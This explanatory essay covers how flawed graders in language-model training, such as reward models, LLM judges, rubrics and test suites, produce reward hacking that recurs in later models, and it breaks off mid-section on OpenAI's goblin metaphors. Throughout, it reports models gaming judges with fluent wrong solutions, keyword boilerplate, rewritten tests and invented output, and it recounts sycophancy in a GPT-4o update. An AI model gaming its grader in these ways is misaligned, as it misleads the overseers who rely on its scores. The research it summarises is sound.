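# Why fixing a model without fixing its grader lets the same failure come back

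## How graders train and score language models

Starting with GPT-5.1, successive OpenAI models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one training reward that scored such metaphors higher. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the habit returned in that model.

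These rewards come from graders. A grader is anything that scores a model's output. It can be a second model trained to predict what people prefer, a language model instructed to mark answers, a list of criteria, an answer key or a suite of software tests. Developers use graders in training, where the scores change the model, and in evaluation, where people use the scores to judge how good the model is. No grader matches its owner's wishes exactly. A grader has a flaw when it consistently credits something its owner does not want or fails to credit something its owner does want. Removing the resulting fault from one model leaves the grader's flaw in place for the next training run.

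### One training step

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of it, and then tune the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, and graders shape the model's behaviour most directly at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its answers, and updates it so that higher-rated answers become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Research papers call the model being trained the "policy", but "trained model" is a plainer name.

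A widespread version of the loop, group relative policy optimization, compares answers to the same prompt with one another. The trained model samples a group of $G$ answers, and the grader gives answer $i$ the score $r_i$. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write the answer's "advantage" as its score minus the group's mean:

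$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. (The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the size of the push and leaves its direction alone.)

Suppose a prompt asks why bread dough rises, and the grader scores answers from 0 to 1 but adds 0.8 to any answer that is long and sounds certain. These scores are invented.

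| Answer | Fair score | Actual score | Fair advantage | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| B: correct, a little vague | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| C: wrong and short | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| D: wrong, long and certain | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.25 | +0.35 |

The update now gives answer D the reinforcement that A should have received. It also makes B less likely, even though B is correct and the grader scored it accurately, because the bonus for D raises the mean score from 0.45 to 0.65, which puts B below the mean. The update contains no information about why D scored well, so it reinforces everything about D, including its length, its certain tone and its mistake. The mistake is specific to bread, but length and certainty recur on later prompts, so the model is reinforced for them repeatedly.

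A bonus that every answer in the group receives cancels out, because it raises the mean by the same amount. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with nearly equal scores contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers are wrong. So a flaw in the grader reinforces a habit only while some answers in the group show the habit and others don't.

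Many training runs add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty restrains good and bad changes alike, because it does not depend on whether a score was deserved. It can keep the model from fully exploiting a flaw in the grader, but it also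 slows progress on everything else.

### Reward hacking, false accepts and false rejects

Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without doing the task better. Some researchers use the term only when pursuing a higher score lowers true quality. Padding that raises the score but makes the answer neither better nor worse counts only under the broader definition. In practice, people look for scores that diverge. Baldo and colleagues, for example, identify reward hacking when performance on an outside benchmark declines while the grader's score keeps rising.

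A model doesn't need cunning to exploit its grader's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that merely keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to concentrate a model on those mistakes.

The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players expect to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The grader was the game's points counter, which worked as programmed.

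When a grader passes or fails an answer, it can go wrong in two directions. A false accept is a bad answer that the grader passes; a false reject is a good answer that it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the rates as $\rho^+$ (the share of wrong answers that pass) and $\rho^-$ (the share of correct answers that fail). On average a correct answer then scores $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one $\rho^+$, so the lead that correctness earns is

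$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In one study in the survey, a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives a lead of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false accepts and 10.4% false rejects, for a lead of about 0.90.

These averages don't show whether a grader's errors follow a pattern, which matters most for a recurring failure. Errors spread randomly among the wrong answers only weaken the training signal, because they give the model nothing to imitate. But if the grader accepts wrong answers that share an opening phrase or format, the model can learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic, and a grader flaw is an error of this kind.

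### Where a flaw enters each kind of grader

A reward model is a language model that developers retrain to give each answer a single score. Its training data are comparisons: people see two answers to a prompt and choose one. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

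The left side is the probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$. Training adjusts the scores $r$ until the gaps between them predict the recorded choices as well as possible. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% prefer the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88% do. Training uses only the choices, not the reasons for them, so any feature that correlates with being chosen can end up affecting the score.

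Length is the standard example of a bias that reward models learn. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in comparison data, which is enough to teach a reward model to treat length as quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on these problems. They also found biases related to answer order and in favour of the styles of particular models.

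A reward model also inherits biases from the language model it started as, so cleaner comparisons would not be enough to fix it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and relationships. More data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. In an exploratory run with a third base model, Qwen, that many comparisons did not close the gap.

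An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score answers, usually with no special training for the job. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a typical one, giving it a school-level arithmetic problem and a proposed solution and asking whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The prompt did not include the correct answer, so the judge was reference-free. The training score was the judge's confidence in "Yes" relative to "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the runs had no KL penalty.

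One accepted answer shows how such a judge fails. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with several times as many parameters as the one it was marking, scored the solution 0.82 and passed it. The solution was fluent and wrong only in the last sum, so it looked very much like a correct one.

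The pass mark is itself a source of error. To count false accepts, Wang set the mark separately for each pairing of judge and trained model, at the score that 80% of correct answers reached before training. One in five correct answers therefore failed, while between 16% and 56% of wrong answers passed, depending on the pairing. A higher mark would have passed fewer wrong answers but failed more correct ones.

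The wording of the judge's prompt also matters, but it is easy to overrate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. In the same project, an automatic optimizer that was rewriting another model's instructions found the keywords the judge weighted heavily and made every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

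A rubric breaks the judgement into a written list of criteria, each with a weight. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. The judge can make mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer meets only one of a criterion's two requirements. The list itself can also be flawed, and a better judge doesn't fix that. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to correctness that the judge must verify or to things that should be absent. The imbalance was smaller, at 76.1% to 22.5%, in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Rubrics probably lean this way because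 it is far easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways an answer might mislead. As a result, an answer that adds a required fact and a false claim gains credit for the fact and often loses none for the claim.

Answer keys can misgrade a model even though they look like the safest graders, with a program comparing the model's final answer to a stored one. Some stored answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. More often, the stored answer is too narrow. A checker that compares strings of characters can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and in one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Scores also depend heavily on checker settings that few people look at. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers.

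Test suites, which serve as the answer key for code, tend to make the opposite error of accepting wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong about whatever the tests leave out. The original tests of MBPP, another programming benchmark, passed 15.3% of samples that a more thorough set rejected, although on inspection only about half of those samples were wrong. A model with permission to edit the test files can also pass by rewriting them, even if the original tests contain no mistakes.

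Answer keys tend to reject correct answers and model judges tend to accept wrong ones, but not always. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker actually tests and who built it, and they cite a reward model that passed 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of correct ones. A grader's owner therefore has to measure both error rates.

### Graders that train and graders that report

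A flaw in the grader changes the model if the score is used as a reward, but if people only read the score, the flaw misleads them and leaves the model unchanged.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of the second case. The company's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader penalized "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". With those problems fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model acts), the model scored 95%. The scaffold accounts for some of that rise, but nobody had retrained the model in between.

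Errors in a grader used for reporting can also make a model look better than it is. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's reviewers read a sample of 15 code changes, they judged none of them fit to merge as it stood. The tests covered core function, and maintainers require more than that. If the same tests had been used as a reward, training would not have rewarded the model for meeting the other requirements.

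Training and scoring are hard to keep separate. A team that uses benchmark scores to pick which version to release, or keeps only high-scoring answers as training data, also selects for the grader's errors, even if it never calls the score a reward. Developers therefore need a held-out check, a measure of true quality that they never use as a reward or show to the grader. For this check, Wang measured accuracy against the known answers to 200 problems kept out of training.

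OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o involved both kinds of failure. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, so the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user trial and released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days.

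## What each new model learns from the same grader

If a fault comes from the grader, other models trained against the same grader should develop it too. This happens only if the new model encounters the grader's mistake during training and what it learns from the mistake carries over to questions it never trained on. Recent experiments test both conditions, though only on small models.

### Twelve pairings of judge and model

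Wang's study of judge hacking comes close to testing the first condition directly, because it uses the same frozen judge to grade more than one model and repeats each run with several random seeds. The study trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. It used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 judge-model pairings and 42 runs. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded.

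To measure the damage, Wang compared the false-accept rate $\rho^+$ with its value before training, $\rho^+_0$:

$$h = \frac{\rho^+ - \rho^+_0}{1 - \rho^+_0}$$

Here $h$ is 0 if the judge's false-accept rate has not changed and 1 if the judge passes every wrong answer. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller model, false accepts rose from 26.5% to 86%, so $h$ was about 0.81. In the table, "steps" is the training step at which $h$ reached 0.5 in each run, and "depth" is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. Acceptance and accuracy were measured on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

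| Judge | Trained model | Judge accepts | True accuracy | Steps, by run | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 18, 21 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 22, 20 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27, 23, 21, 34 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 30, 41, 45, 34 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | >150, >150, >250, 119 | 0.37 |
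| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 88, 90, 51, >150 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 26, 44, 45, 45 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 46, 45 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 56, 40, 48, 34 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 15, 23, 19, 20 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 26, 25, 22, 26 | 0.85 |
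| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | not logged | 61% → 46.5% | 29, 32, 26, 35 | 0.98 |

In 38 of the 42 runs, $h$ passed the halfway mark, and the four exceptions all involved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Repeated runs mostly passed it at similar times. Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang logged it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell, with no pairing's average ever more than 4 points above its starting value. In the worst case, the smallest OLMo judge ended up accepting practically every answer from a model that got 2% of them right.

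The models learned to exploit broadly the same flaw. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of the wrong answers the judges had passed, and nearly all were fluent, confident solutions. The first error was usually a wrong plan (127 answers), an arithmetic mistake (54) or a misread quantity (28). The surface details varied more. For instance, two of the four runs of the 0.5B model against the smaller Llama judge largely dropped the answer format their prompt asked for. So anyone checking whether an old fault has returned should look for the general failure, in this case convincing wrong solutions, rather than the wording of earlier outputs.

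The problem would not have been visible in the training logs. In 11 of the 12 pairings, true accuracy on the training problems rose early in the run, which looks like learning. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the models had mostly become more consistent. Their random samples more often gave the answer that was already most likely, and the accuracy of that most likely answer barely changed.

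Wang also ran a control with the same recipe but with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress may have had nothing to do with the judge. Its collapses did depend on the judge, since it finished at 32%, about where it started, when trained on correct answers, compared with 2% and 9% under the two weakest judges.

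Better judges limited the damage. Wang scored each judge by how reliably it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one before training. Across the 12 pairings, this score had a rank correlation of −0.69 with depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The larger judge in each family also limited the damage more, but size did not predict depth well across families. The judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo) against the same model.

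The 12 pairings cannot settle whether the judge's own quality matters or its lead over the trained model. One comparison, planned before the runs, is evidence against the lead. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet that pairing reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. But the two explanations overlap because Wang computes the lead as the judge's quality minus a constant for each trained model, and there are only two trained models. The correlation of depth with the lead was −0.30, which is not statistically distinguishable from −0.69 in these data. If the lead is what matters, a judge that holds up against the current model could fail against a stronger successor.

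### Why some runs miss the flaw

Most of Wang's judges failed every time, but many grader flaws cause failure less consistently. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four planted biases, one at a time, on each of two tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in two of those eight cases, the trained models never exploited the bias.

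Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation that fits in one line. They studied 14 kinds of junk answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", that some judges mark as correct even when they can see the reference answer. A model can only learn a trick that it happens to produce and that the judge happens to reward. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

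$$E = N \, p \, \rho^+$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that show the pattern, and $\rho^+$ is the judge's false-accept rate for that pattern. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes half the time earns about five undeserved rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of answers earns 0.7.

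In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a pattern, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The same judge could therefore lead to a different first exploit when the starting model changed. In some runs, the first exploit was later replaced by a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

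In the main runs, the model did not learn to use any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, an exposure below 0.03, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its fine-tuning data to see any exploitation. Three control runs without planted patterns showed none in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On hard problems few honest answers earn a reward, so a trick that the judge accepts stands out from its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage.

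A clean run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound. The flaw may still be there and appear only when a base model produces the pattern that triggers it or when the prompts are harder.

The same arithmetic suggests why Wang's models hardly ever missed. Their exploit was an ordinary wrong solution, and they produced plenty of those from the start. Early in training about 78% of the smaller model's sampled answers were wrong, and the 1.5B Qwen judge passed 45% of its wrong answers. Out of 64 answers per step, that is roughly 22 undeserved passes. (Wang's reward was a continuous score and these passes cover a whole class of errors, so the comparison with 1.92 is loose.)

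### Eleven rejected answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) address the second condition, what a model learns from its grader and applies to new questions. They ran 814 training runs on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained a model on 750 short factual questions and tested it on about 750 others. The model scored 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering scored higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model was right more than half the time.

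The graders included answer keys, five reference-free judges about the same size as the trained models, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The smaller judges were too lenient at their default setting. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained against it learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the pass mark. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

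At that setting, the Qwen judge passed an answer only if it gave the answer a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It gave 0.96 to "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic. The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

Yue and Vance wrote a separate list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training against the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and about 1% of the present-day states. Before training, it had named the capital of the Roman Empire correctly in 32 out of 32 samples. All six models trained with this judge declined to answer that question but still named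 the capital of Kazakhstan.

Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question about a former state, six naming the right capital and two saying "I don't know". The grader gives 1 for an answer it accepts, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an answer it rejects. If it accepts the capital, the group's mean reward is 0.875, so the right answer has an advantage of +0.125 and "I don't know" has −0.375. If it rejects the capital, the mean falls to 0.125, and the advantages become −0.125 for the right answer and +0.375 for "I don't know". Each false rejection therefore trains the model to abstain, and the questions where this happened had an obvious feature in common.

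Part of the 98% comes from strictness alone. When Yue and Vance used an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, tuned so that models trained with it abstained as often as those trained with the judges, Llama still lost about half of the former-state capitals. A more lenient setting, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, gives better evidence. There they copied the Qwen judge's rejections onto the training questions, removed the judge, and set the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers by hand. With all 12 accepted, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs). Changing only those 12 verdicts to rejections raised this to 90% (93%, 100% and 79%).

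Fewer than 12 rejections can be enough to make a model refuse more often. In a stricter version of the experiment, built from another judge's verdicts, Llama refused 31% of the capitals with none of the 12 rejected, 85% with four and 97% with all 12. Qwen's figures were 15%, 41% and 76%.

The trained models also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. The strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The models trained against it refused 89% and 5%, respectively. They came close to following a rule of refusing questions about former states and answering the others, so a team that measures only the grader's error rates can underestimate the fault it will produce.

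The loss is not visible in the usual summary figures. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. The judges changed which questions the models refused, while the total stayed about the same.

Combining judges did not help. Yue and Vance took a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, because judges from different developers wrongly reject many of the same answers. Models trained against the jury refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. A looser jury would have rejected only two to four of the 12 training answers, but Yue and Vance did not train against one.

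Besides answers involving former states, the judges had rejected many correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". In a test on 2,569 new questions, the Llama models trained on the judges' verdicts refused 83% of the questions of this form that the untrained model had almost always answered correctly. Models trained with random rejections refused 42% of them, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

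### Withheld answers and lost answers

Reinforcement learning changed when the models answered but had little effect on what they could answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, Llama models trained with the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states they had refused to answer about.

An answer key can do more damage than a biased judge. On NQ-open, a set of real search questions, the answer key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right, compared with 4–13% for the keys of the other two question sets. These rejections fell on every kind of question, so the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly below its untrained version. Four of six Qwen runs learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything. When Yue and Vance blocked that response, those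 four got 4% of the questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

Other work finds false rejects much less harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic using graders with deliberate errors. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then kept improving at arithmetic.

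The two results are compatible because the tasks rewarded different alternatives. In the arithmetic task, a model could recover its reward only by giving a correct answer in another form, while in the trivia task it could receive 0.5 for giving up. Egashira and colleagues also note that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, training there can at best produce a plateau.

### Which errors spread

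Yue and Vance's main claim is that models learn a verdict on one answer only for that answer, but generalize a verdict on a kind of question or a form of answer. They tested the first part with a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs, chosen by a hash function so that its mistakes had no pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, so the models had memorized which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

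To compare errors, they divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The result is 0 if none of the effect carried over and 1 if all of it did.

| Grader error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 0.09 |
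| Rejects the correct answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects correct answers on particular question types | 0.77–0.87 |

The model answers new questions without the grader, so it can use only the question and its own draft answer. A grading error spreads to new questions if it is tied to a feature of either one, such as the answer's length or whether the question concerns a former state.

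The direction of the error seems to matter less. Yue and Vance tested whether false rejects carry over more than false accepts because they are more predictable, and found no clear difference (0.04, interval −0.19 to 0.27).

The graders' correct verdicts on single answers also did little to help models on new questions, which is more surprising. Models trained with the answer key, with Sonnet or with a judge that could see the reference answer were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. The graders' knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. So a more knowledgeable grader removes harmful patterns, but on this kind of task it transfers very little of its knowledge to the model.

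Evidence from other tasks fits the distinction. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, which a model can include in every answer. When the word was "python", models learned to write code followed by invented output. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an error-free grader. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because a model can open with that word and still solve the problem correctly. By contrast, the incomplete test suites of MBPP, a programming benchmark, raised one model's training reward by 8.37 points but changed its held-out accuracy by only 0.20. Gupta and Joshi class these as errors the model cannot turn into a strategy. That is probably because each suite misses bugs specific to its own problem.

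### Why false accepts spread in Wang's runs

Wang's results seem to contradict this. In the trivia experiments, models memorized the wrong answers that their judge accepted but applied almost nothing from them to new questions. In Wang's experiments, false accepts were the whole problem, and their effect extended to new questions, since acceptance rose on held-out problems.

The most likely reason is that a model can learn different things from the two tasks. A trivia answer is a few words long, so a wrong one has little form to copy. A solution to a word problem runs to several lines, and it can look right by being orderly, sounding confident and ending with a clear total. A model can write this way for any problem, whether or not the total is correct. On this reading, the model that earned a pass for adding 5, 8 and 28 and getting 31 learned a little more about how to write solutions that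 this judge passes, rather than learning the number 31.

The training schedules support the same conclusion. Yue and Vance's models went through 750 questions about five times, and with each repeat they memorized more of the wrong answers that the grader accepted. A 150-step run in Wang's study drew 1,200 problems from a pool of 5,473, so few if any problems were repeated. The model had almost no chance to exploit a memorized answer, so whatever raised the judge's scores had to work across different problems.

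A third difference is that Yue and Vance used a KL penalty and Wang did not. When Yue and Vance removed theirs, between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed, compared with 8–17% with the penalty, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. In one run without the penalty, a small model from the Granite family gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted it. The model was exploiting the form of its answers even though the task was trivia, which looks much more like Wang's results.

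Nobody has yet varied answer length, repetition and the KL penalty separately in one experiment, so we can only guess how much each one matters. I expect answer length to matter most in everyday use, since most tasks that need an LLM judge call for long answers.

### Rewarding a model for its own majority answer

If a model learns little from a grader's knowledge of individual answers, a grader without that knowledge might work as well. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. When at least 20 answers agreed, the majority answer served as the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method needs no judge and uses labels only to choose the cut-off.

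Averaged over two models and three question sets, the result was 0.2 points below the answer key's on a 100-point scale (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen refused to answer for 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama for 11%, compared with 82% and 98% under the strict Qwen judge. Better graders still led to higher scores, by an average of 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that could see the reference answer.

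The method also has a flaw, because it relies on the model's confidence. Qwen was badly overconfident on the TriviaQA question set, where its answers weren't right half the time until 29 of the 32 samples agreed. With the cut-off at 20, training rewarded many wrong answers and the model finished 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 fixed this, but finding the right value requires some labelled questions. A cut-off that is too strict brings back the earlier fault. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the questions on former-state capitals.

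Longer training may also be a problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when models train at scale on rewards derived from their own outputs, performance eventually collapses, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance set the votes before training and stopped after 120 steps, so their result provides little evidence about longer runs.

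### How far these results reach

The trained models in these studies are far smaller than current commercial systems, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in larger models. When Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements on three smaller models, the judges' false rejects still spread, but more weakly. A grader can also make a fault likely without determining how severe it will be in the next model. At the more lenient setting, five Llama runs with the same Qwen judge refused anywhere from 10% to 68% of the former-state capitals.

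Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and judges that reason may behave differently. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in models trained against non-reasoning judges, while models trained against reasoning judges also improved according to a stronger judge. However, Wang notes that those models did well partly by producing adversarial outputs, so the stronger judge could be exploited too.

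The largest gap in the evidence concerns long, open-ended answers. Both categories that Yue and Vance's models lost came from one set of trivia questions. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests that a model might refuse on safety grounds. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so a model would have had no pattern to learn, and Yue and Vance did not go on to train a model.

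## How to test whether the grader is the source of a failure

When successive models show the same fault, a shared grader is only one possible cause. The models usually share other things too, such as a base model, training data and tasks, and any of these can carry a fault from one model to the next. Four tests help tell these causes apart, listed from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | What it takes | Result that implicates the grader | Result that points elsewhere |
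|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find where the failure clusters | Logs, and a record of which reward applied to which prompts | The failure is far more common where one reward applied | The failure is equally common everywhere, or was just as common before training |
| 2. Score matched pairs of answers | A few hundred calls to the grader | Answers with the suspect feature score higher | Scores differ no more than when the grader marks the same answer twice |
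| 3. Compare acceptance with a held-out check | Reliable labels for a few hundred answers | Acceptance rises and true quality does not | Both rise together |
| 4. Retrain with the suspect verdicts changed | Several short training runs | The failure disappears | The failure persists |

Only the last test directly shows that changing the grader's verdicts changes the model. The other tests are worth running first because they take little effort and identify which verdicts to change.

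### Where the failure clusters

The spread of "goblin" and "gremlin" in OpenAI's models shows how much the first two tests can reveal. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The increase also didn't indicate its cause, because many things change between models.

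GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI found a pattern across personality settings. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful, enthusiastic about science and appreciative of the world's strangeness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common as in the rest of ChatGPT:

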